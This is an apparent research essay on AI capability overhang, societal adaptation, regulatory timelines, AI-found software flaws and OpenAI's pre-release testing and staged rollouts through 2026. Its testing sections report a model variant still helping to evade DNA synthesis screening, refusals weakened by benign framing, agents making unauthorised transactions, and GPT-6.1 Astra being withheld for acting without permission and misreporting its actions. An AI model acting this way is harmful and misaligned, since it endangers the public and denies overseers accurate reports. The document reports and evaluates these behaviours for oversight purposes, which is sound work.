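A LessWrong reader responded to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* by proposing the naval treaties between the world wars as an example. Countries built few large warships under the treaties while aircraft kept improving, and after 1941 the United States built aircraft carriers rapidly. When Heninger looked into it, the figures seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He also learned that some of the figures were wrong by a factor of ten. The war also explains the shipbuilding without any overhang. Another reader thought the best evidence was in AI itself, where researchers have often broken records quickly by trying known methods on new hardware.

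Heninger's study is reasonable evidence against the claim that a pause would certainly end in a leap. It includes several hundred graphs, but the evidence is limited because very few of those technologies had ever paused for an outside reason. The study also has little bearing on secret development. A company that works in private keeps its staff, its investors and its demand for chips, so none of Heninger's reasons for a slow recovery apply. Secrecy could therefore still lead to the 27x jump in the illustration, even if pauses never cause one.

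### How smooth has progress been?

The argument assumes that AI improves in small steps unless someone interrupts it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, at 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year.

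Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the rate of improvement rose by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, also accelerated that year, by 40%. So the new training method nearly doubled the speed of progress without causing a leap in the overall score. For someone planning to adapt in small steps, this is almost as awkward as a leap, because a plan that allowed a year for each step would have had to cut that to about six months.

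The figures for late 2026 are harder to interpret. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. In November, Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's scores, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and asked whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. A seven-point gain would normally take six months. Part of the gap may come from recalculation, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, and earlier scores can move by a few points.

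An average can also rise smoothly while individual abilities jump. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1. Scores rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on a coding test, but from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic said the model's skill extended to robot tasks it had never specifically trained for. Frequent releases did not prevent that jump, but they allowed people to discover it within weeks.

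OpenAI's own step that month looked more modest. By its account, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and by 9 on a test of scientific work, and did so at less than a third of the cost. If cost roughly tracks computing power, the same chips could now do three times as much of that work. At its recent pace of building, OpenAI would otherwise have needed about a year to achieve that increase. Better software can therefore create a compute overhang suddenly, without new data centres that outsiders could see.

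Such gains could become much larger if AI takes over the research that produces them. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a plan for a hypothetical developer that might reach vastly superhuman AI within a year of automating its software research. This is a planning assumption, not a forecast, and experiments on new algorithms also need chips, which could slow progress. Still, Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement. People did most of the research behind the steady trend from 2024 to 2026, so that trend is a poorer guide to progress once models do more of the research.

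## Did society use the time that gradual release gave it?

Small steps in capability help society only if people use the time between them to prepare, and so far they have done so unevenly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one Firefox release in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). The European Union, by contrast, will not apply its first rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, five years after ChatGPT appeared.

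### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. By that definition, a company adapts when it teaches its staff to recognise fraudulent emails. OpenAI does not adapt society when it trains a model to refuse a request or bans a fraudster, because both limit what people can do with the model.

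Bernardi and colleagues divide society's responses to harmful uses of AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, the company can practise avoidance by making employees' contact details harder to find. Its defence can include training staff and restricting who may open sensitive files, so that the emails fail. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones in advance to reduce the damage from a theft. Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked, a capacity Bernardi and colleagues call resilience. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time, but note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

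For AI, outsiders can check whether people know what the models can do, whether rules are in force and defences in place, and whether schools and workplaces have changed their practices. Announcements are weak evidence of any of these, because a bill protects no one until it takes effect and a software patch protects only the people who install it.

The time available also depends on the threat. Adaptation time ends when a stronger model arrives, but a hospital worried about hackers needs to know when hackers will get the abilities that the best models already have. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can see what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when those actors can do it. The first model to reach a given level of ability is expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly.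 Restricting access can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but probably can't prevent it permanently.

Toner suggested that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous abilities, and that researchers could do so by forecasting those abilities earlier. She warned that the buffer might still be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, especially for operators of critical infrastructure. She was much less confident that adaptation would help against AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

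Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how short a buffer can be. This average is for general ability, so the lag in hacking or biology may be longer or shorter. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, let alone bring one into force.

### How long the law took

The table counts from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to the dates on which some of the main rules take effect.

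| Rule | Takes effect | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 on frontier models and SB 243 on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| EU powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| New York's RAISE Act on frontier models | 1 January 2027 | 49 |
| First EU duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 60 |

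For a year, makers of general-purpose models such as GPT-5 had duties under the EU's AI Act that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The Commission gained its enforcement powers about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start the same day, but the EU delayed them by 16 months.

A late law can still be useful. The EU's duties came too late for ChatGPT's first version, but they apply to both old and new general-purpose models and were in place for GPT-6 Astra. General rules, such as a duty to assess and reduce serious risks, should stay useful longer than rules about a particular product, though they protect people less well if a new model brings a danger that the regulator does not know how to assess.

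The United States responded faster at first. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2026 the country still had no binding federal rule on how companies develop or release frontier models.

States have filled part of the gap. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators also worked on AI bills in Illinois, including SB 315, and on further bills in California in 2026.

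More than three years after ChatGPT, the federal government and AI companies were still working out how to handle a release. The government can act quickly without a general AI law, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release. But an order about one model does not set rules for other developers. OpenAI accepted a period of government access before the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. It said it was working with the administration on an executive order about cybersecurity and a repeatable process for later models.

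### Patching software before attackers find the flaws

Software security is the area where a model can do the most to prepare society for its own release. A model that finds a flaw can help the software's maker fix it before attackers have a similar model. Some of the results can also be counted.

In June 2026 OpenAI and Trail of Bits, a security company, started a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledged that finding flaws does not by itself protect users and that maintainers already had more reports than they had time for. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Trail of Bits assigned all its security researchers to the effort and worked on 19 projects. OpenAI also reported that, in separate work, its researchers found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs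 JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of V8's protective barriers.

Researchers used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into software. SiliconANGLE reported that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The contestants may have been relying on that flaw, though the timing does not prove it.

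OpenAI's largest test involved Linux, the operating system underneath Android phones and most cloud computing. In mid-October 2026 it ran a new model, then unreleased, on the Linux kernel, the core of the system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the work proceeded:

1. Agents chose the roughly 7% of the code that mattered for security and that an ordinary user could reach.
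2. Other agents searched it and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each flaw on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724.
4. The last group wrote working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.

The model also wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, at a total cost of $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. That is about $1,280 per flaw, a small sum for a software company and for many criminals. CNA reported that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 were already known to somebody but still worked against the latest kernel.

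*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that maintainers had already patched 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux when OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis, so some of those patches may not have resulted from its reports. Another 43 flaws had patches in staging, a step short of a finished repair. Even if the two groups did not overlap, only 11% of the flaws had reached either stage. People were already publicly discussing 299 of the flaws, which could help attackers as well as maintainers.

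On 5 November OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. By then the company had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A count of fixed flaws from the day of the release would be more useful than one from the end of October, because maintainers may have fixed many more by then. But a patch in the main Linux kernel still has to reach phones, servers and routers through the companies that distribute Linux, and some old devices never receive it.

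The model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Reports differ on how many Mozilla has repaired. CNA wrote that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported fixes for many of them, and ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* wrote that Mozilla had patched them. Together, these reports suggest that repairs were well under way but nobody had published a reliable count.

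Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, praised GPT-6 Cyber for finding serious flaws in a browser that his colleagues had already hardened with several generations of frontier AI. This implies that the work must be repeated with each stronger model. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 flaws in Linux with the same testing system. If maintainers had fixed all of them, GPT-6 Cyber would still have found at least 782 others.

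### Are maintainers keeping up?

Around 2024, the Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* in Tom's Hardware. Most were sound, but many were duplicates, because researchers were running the same tools on the same code and could not see one another's reports. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

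The project responded within months by changing its rules. Researchers must now treat a flaw found with AI as public, report it directly to the people responsible for that code and include a tested way to reproduce it. Developers may submit AI-written code if they label it and take responsibility for it.

The extra work has kept growing, however. Linux was approaching 2,000 security fixes per release in August 2026, up from about 500 in earlier years. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reported that one maintainer described his team as "completely overwhelmed" and estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches he had recently handled were minor AI-driven changes. Developers have also begun to remove old drivers, the code that runs particular hardware, because too few people still use them to justify the time spent investigating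 their flaws.

By November, the maintainer of BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, had told Torvalds that fixes were arriving faster than new reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* quotes Torvalds as saying that most other areas had not reached that point. OpenAI's 948 findings also suggest that many flaws can remain even as the backlog of reports shrinks.

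Figures for the whole industry are less encouraging. According to ITPro, Google's threat researchers reported in October that monthly disclosures of software flaws had more than doubled since January, and that the number of flaws attackers were exploiting had risen similarly. More disclosures could just mean that defenders are searching harder, but a similar rise in exploited flaws means that attackers are benefiting too, or at least that defenders have not yet stopped them.

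Linux and Firefox are also among the best-staffed open-source projects. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, put GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the equipment protecting electrical circuits. Plant operators cannot always stop their machines to install an update, so such flaws may stay unpatched much longer than those in a browser. OpenAI has announced $1 billion in grants for defenders with few resources, but even with funding, they cannot immediately find engineers who know a decades-old control system.

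### Schools, firms and young workers

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its launch, and reversed the decision in May. Changing homework, examinations and teacher training is harder than blocking a website, and after more than two years many schools had not even set a policy on AI. RAND, a research organisation, found in surveys published in 2025 that about half of American students and teachers used AI for school, while fewer than half of principals said that their school or district had a policy or guidance on it.

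Businesses were also slow to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau's regular survey found that 3.7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, the share was still just under 10%. Adoption is a poor measure of adaptation, since a firm can buy chatbot subscriptions without training its staff or deciding who checks the output. The slow pace supports Altman's remark about the economy's inertia, and it probably spared workers a sudden shock.

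Young people may be feeling the effects first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The comparison is careful, but heavy hiring during the pandemic and higher interest rates afterwards may explain part of the decline in some of those occupations, such as programming.

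By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. Both results can be true, because average pay may stay flat while firms hire fewer beginners.

If AI is behind the American decline, gradual release gave researchers early warning. Adapting would mean that governments, colleges and employers acted on that warning, for instance by paying for apprenticeships or giving beginners other ways to gain experience. The studies measure only the damage, so they cannot show whether anyone has done this.

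### What did public release cause?

Some responses clearly depended on public use. New York's schools blocked ChatGPT because pupils could use it. California passed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, only after deaths that families linked to chatbots. Legislators were drawing on experience that laboratories had not provided. The bill's sponsor introduced it in January 2025, after a case involving Character.AI rather than OpenAI. It gained support when the parents of a teenage ChatGPT user sued OpenAI that August.

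The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and governments were already negotiating rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out nineteen months later. ChatGPT drew much more attention to those rules, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the makers of foundation models, its term for large models with many uses. Without ChatGPT, Europe would probably still have regulated AI, but with weaker or later rules for models like OpenAI's.

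The evidence from software security supports early access more than public release. OpenAI's own staff found the Linux flaws with a model the public did not have, and they could have sent the same reports to maintainers even if OpenAI had never planned to sell it. The independent researchers who sent a flood of reports, however, needed tools they could use themselves. They found many real flaws and pushed the kernel project to change its rules, but their reports placed a considerable burden on its maintainers.

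Regulators have also learned from the companies' practices. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several companies, including OpenAI, had already adopted voluntarily. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues cited reports that the UK's AI safety institute had not received access to frontier models before their release. In 2026 the institute, by then renamed, was testing GPT-6 Astra and publishing unfavorable results. Public attention made it easier for governments to fund such bodies, even though the testing takes place in private.

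How much ChatGPT sped all this up depends on what would have happened without it. If OpenAI alone had kept its chatbot secret, another company would probably have released one before long, as OpenAI's leaders feared in November 2022. If every leading laboratory had kept its models private, governments and the public might not have learned what the models could do until years later. Compared with that kind of secrecy, public release deserves substantial credit, because it gave governments and the public something to react to while most mistakes were still small.

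OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, before any legislature could reasonably have acted. Even an attentive government may get little warning of a particular danger. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it reported that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at writing working attacks.

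OpenAI has described the same pressure on defenders. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced GPT-5.6 Cyber on 10 August 2026 as a way to equip trusted defenders before attackers used AI at scale. On 5 November, 87 days later, OpenAI opened that model to all customers approved for its most permissive security tier and gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber.

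## How long did OpenAI test its models before release?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release in November 2026. These periods don't show that OpenAI's testing got shorter, because the first is measured from the end of training and the second from the day one outside group got access.

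### Three measures of testing time

Accounts of OpenAI's testing use at least three different intervals:

- The time from the end of training to release includes everything the developer does with a trained model, such as safety work, product design and waiting for a good launch date. It overstates the time spent on tests.
- The time from first outside access to release indicates how early independent testers could start. They may have started on an unfinished version, though, or lost access well before the launch.
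- The time from the final version to release is all that anyone had for testing what the public would actually get.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, gives it to outside testers on 1 March, changes how the model refuses requests on 20 March and releases it on 1 April. The developer could truthfully claim a testing period of 90, 31 or 12 days, depending on the starting date it chose. News reports often give the time that a particular team spent on its tests instead.

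### From GPT-4 to o3

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model finished training in August 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and about six and a half to seven and a half months before GPT-4's own release. OpenAI used that time to test the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and ask forecasters whether a release would speed up rivals.

GPT-4o gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, in spring 2024. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date, and testers squeezed them into one week, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

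A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave a more favourable account. The team saw in April that time would be short and agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results. The team member thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

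That week was only the last round of work on GPT-4o. OpenAI said that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the model, and that it had built evaluations around weaknesses in earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development). The fallback plan was sensible because it gave the company a tested alternative, but it also protected the launch date. A week may be too short to investigate a surprising result, even if it is long enough to run a set of tests.

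The complaints returned a year later, when the Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeated the newspaper's comparison between six months of testing for GPT-4 and days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 16 April. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

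This comparison may exaggerate the change because it compares the whole testing period for GPT-4 with the time individual testers had with o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, so some outsiders could have seen an earlier version months before the release, though they would still have needed time to test the later version.

Two days before o3, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Readers therefore had no safety report at launch from which to judge how OpenAI had tested the model or for how long.

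### The 2026 models

SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran automated benchmarks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand. They could sometimes weaken a refusal by giving a request a harmless-sounding purpose. But they did not test jailbreaks systematically, and SecureBio said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

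OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company gave the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June at the American government's request. The wider release followed on 9 July, with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). SecureBio tested the model's biological abilities before the first release, but assessed its safeguards with BioTIER, a test of which biology questions a model refuses, only after the partners had access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%.

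It has also become harder to tell when a model's training ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face in July. If the paused training contributed to the version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, training ended less than eight weeks before release.

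The table lists the figures for the main launches. Some figures marked unknown may appear in a system card or an evaluator's report, so an unknown entry does not mean that OpenAI kept the figure secret.

| Model and release | End of training to release | First outside access to release | Final version to release | Time one team spent or had | Source of testing figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 months | Unknown | Unknown | Six months | OpenAI for the first figure, The Decoder for the second |
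| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One week | Sun Journal |
| o1, preview on 12 September 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Days | The Decoder |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| GPT-5.5, by May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One week | SecureBio |
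| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June (limited) and 9 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September 2026 | Possibly under 8 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Three days (Apollo) | OpenAI for the first figure, OpenAI for the second |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | Unknown | At least 22 days | 11 days, for launch candidates | 18 days | SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) |

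Only the testing times for single teams are numerous enough to compare. Even these include both OpenAI staff and outsiders, and both full sets of tests and work on one subject. Still, the fall from six months to about a week is too large to be explained by these differences alone, especially as people involved in the testing complained about it. The figures for 2025 and 2026 show no clear trend. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for longer than it had GPT-5.5, while Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

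### SecureBio's 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra

The latest of these assessments is also the best documented.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 22 |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports preliminary findings to OpenAI | 18 |
| 6 November | SecureBio receives updated launch candidates | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 |
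| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

OpenAI gave testers several variants of the same underlying model. Some had all the safeguards planned for the public version. In another, OpenAI switched off the biological classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so testers could see what the model itself would refuse. A "railfree" variant had neither the filters nor any trained tendency to refuse biological requests.

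The main finding came from Advanced Screening Evasion, a test of whether an AI agent can get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, scoring 69.8% compared with 72.8%.

With the filters off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test, but the first GPT-6.2 variant refused 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help with the evasion. SecureBio considered this a partial safeguard at best, because a user could apply the same methods to a dangerous sequence.

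After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests. The variants with full safeguards had blocked them throughout, so an ordinary user would probably not have got this help even without the correction. But the filters would then have been the only layer of defence, and someone might get round them with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer.

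SecureBio found the fault within four days because it already had a suitable test and results from earlier models for comparison. The correction is good evidence that outside testing can make a model safer before release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed the underlying cause, because the same benchmark exposed the fault and confirmed the repair. However, SecureBio limits the risk of a superficial fix by forbidding developers to train on its tests and by reporting only overall scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

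The biology benchmark results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. But it did worse than its predecessor in molecular biology and highly specialised questions. Sequitur Research, another outside evaluator, found large improvements in its own tests, according to Mowshowitz. With more time, the two groups might have compared methods before the launch and worked out why they disagreed.

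### Faster tests and smaller steps

OpenAI's defence of short testing periods is that it now tests faster, starts earlier and changes less from one model to the next.

Automation lets OpenAI test faster. It can use automated attackers and a stock of known jailbreaks to try thousands of prompts overnight, so a day of testing in 2026 may accomplish more than a week did in 2022.

This works only if the right tests already exist. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The result supports OpenAI in one respect, because a well-prepared evaluator learned something important in little time with the model.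 But the institute stressed that the test showed only the model's minimum ability. It would need a harder test to find the upper limit, and it is unlikely to build one in the few weeks between access and release.

OpenAI also tests continuously, on earlier checkpoints and during internal use, so the final round builds on existing results. If an earlier version falls well short of a dangerous ability, a little more training is unlikely to make up the difference, so a brief check of the final version may be enough.

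The argument was more convincing when OpenAI's models were far from its danger thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed a threshold in each of the three areas. The safety of such a model depends heavily on whether its safeguards hold, and these can change shortly before release. OpenAI sent SecureBio updated launch candidates 11 days before the release, so tests of the earlier variants could not establish how well the final safeguards would work.

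The point about smaller steps is reasonable for many updates, because a small change to a familiar model should need less testing than a new system. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In August 2026 OpenAI released another version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same safeguards as the July version, and the July version stayed in use in its coding tools.

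Even a minor update needs a complete check of the safeguards, because a model can lose a safeguard while gaining little ability. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was a modest step in biology, yet its refusals in one important test fell from 100% to 2.1%. OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting some jailbreaks, and it adjusted their refusals before release.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. He had resigned before the GPT-4o tests, which suggests that work on other models was rushed too. Outside evaluators have mostly objected that they had too little time to reach some conclusions, as Apollo did after testing GPT-6 Astra.

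### Better measures than length

Longer access lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, rerun doubtful results and fix mistakes in their own software. Some evaluators get no access to a new model before its release, while others get more than 20 working days. SecureBio had 15 working days to complete its report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Extra testing time helps little if the evaluator has the wrong version of the model. OpenAI switched off the filters when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, but the model still refused so many tasks in a protein-design test that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about the model's ability. With GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio also had railfree variants, which let it measure what the models could do if somebody removed their safeguards.

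SecureBio therefore asks developers for models as close as possible to the release version, and also for models without safety training or filters. It discloses which versions it had and for how long, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. Readers learn more from these details than from the number of days alone. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable results.

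SecureBio had the launch candidates for GPT-6.2 Astra for a week before it delivered its report, and OpenAI then had four days to act on the findings before the launch. If SecureBio had found a serious fault on the last day, OpenAI would have had to fix it and test the fix in those four days, postpone the launch, or release the model with the fault.

The power to delay a release may matter most. Under OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o, a bad test result could change which version the company launched, but not necessarily when. Safety tests had more influence in 2026, when OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes continued without permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release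 over safety concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the replacement arrived nearly two months later.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said OpenAI had to be willing to slow down or stop scaling up its models when it was not confident enough of their safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. In both 2026 cases OpenAI made that decision itself. SecureBio could persuade the company to correct GPT-6.2 Astra, but its published principles give it no veto over a launch. The American government had more influence over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners for 13 days at the government's request.

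## How were reasoning models and agents released in stages?

In September 2024 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which it rated Medium risk. In November 2026 it gave the same kinds of users GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity. Ordinary subscribers did not wait much longer for the second model than for the first, but over those two years OpenAI changed how much of a model's ability it let them use.

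### Longer thinking and real actions

A reasoning model can do more when it has longer to work, so its abilities are hard to determine before a release. OpenAI's security experts tested GPT-6 Astra on a widely used web browser, giving it the source code and up to 64 helper agents but no hints. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have missed it. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. OpenAI cautions that its evaluations show only the minimum a model can do, partly because longer runs might reveal more.

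A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it, but an agent can send an email or make a purchase before anyone has read its reasoning. OpenAI therefore has to control what agents do as well as what they say. One method is a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the agent should stop and ask the user. In simulated office work that OpenAI had deliberately made confusing, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra.

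### Nine rollouts

The table shows how OpenAI introduced its main reasoning models and agents. Plus and Pro are ChatGPT's individual subscriptions, and Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers.

| System | First users | Limits at launch | Rating | How access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Plus and Team subscribers, established API customers | Weekly message quota, no browsing or file uploads | Medium | Business and university plans about a week later, full o1 in December |
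| Operator, 23 January 2025 | Pro subscribers in the United States | User approval for important actions, no banking transactions | Medium | Pro subscribers in more countries in February |
| Deep research, 2 February 2025 | Pro subscribers | Monthly quota, no API access | Medium | Plus and other paid plans on 25 February |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | User approval for important actions, no bank transfers, memory off | High in biology and chemistry | Business and university plans in the following weeks |
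| Atlas, 21 October 2025 | All ChatGPT users with a Mac, but agent mode only on paid plans | Agent could not run code, download files or install extensions | No separate rating | Other operating systems later |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Paid ChatGPT plans | API access delayed, some cybersecurity work limited to vetted users | High in cybersecurity | API later |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | A limited set of Daybreak organisations | Exploit creation blocked | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry | Paid ChatGPT plans and the API planned for the following days |
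| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November 2026 | Selected Daybreak customers | No general access | Critical in cybersecurity | All customers approved for the most permissive tier, planned over the following weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | Paid ChatGPT plans and the API | Reduced cybersecurity refusals only for a small vetted group | Critical in cybersecurity, High in the other two areas | Broad access from the start |

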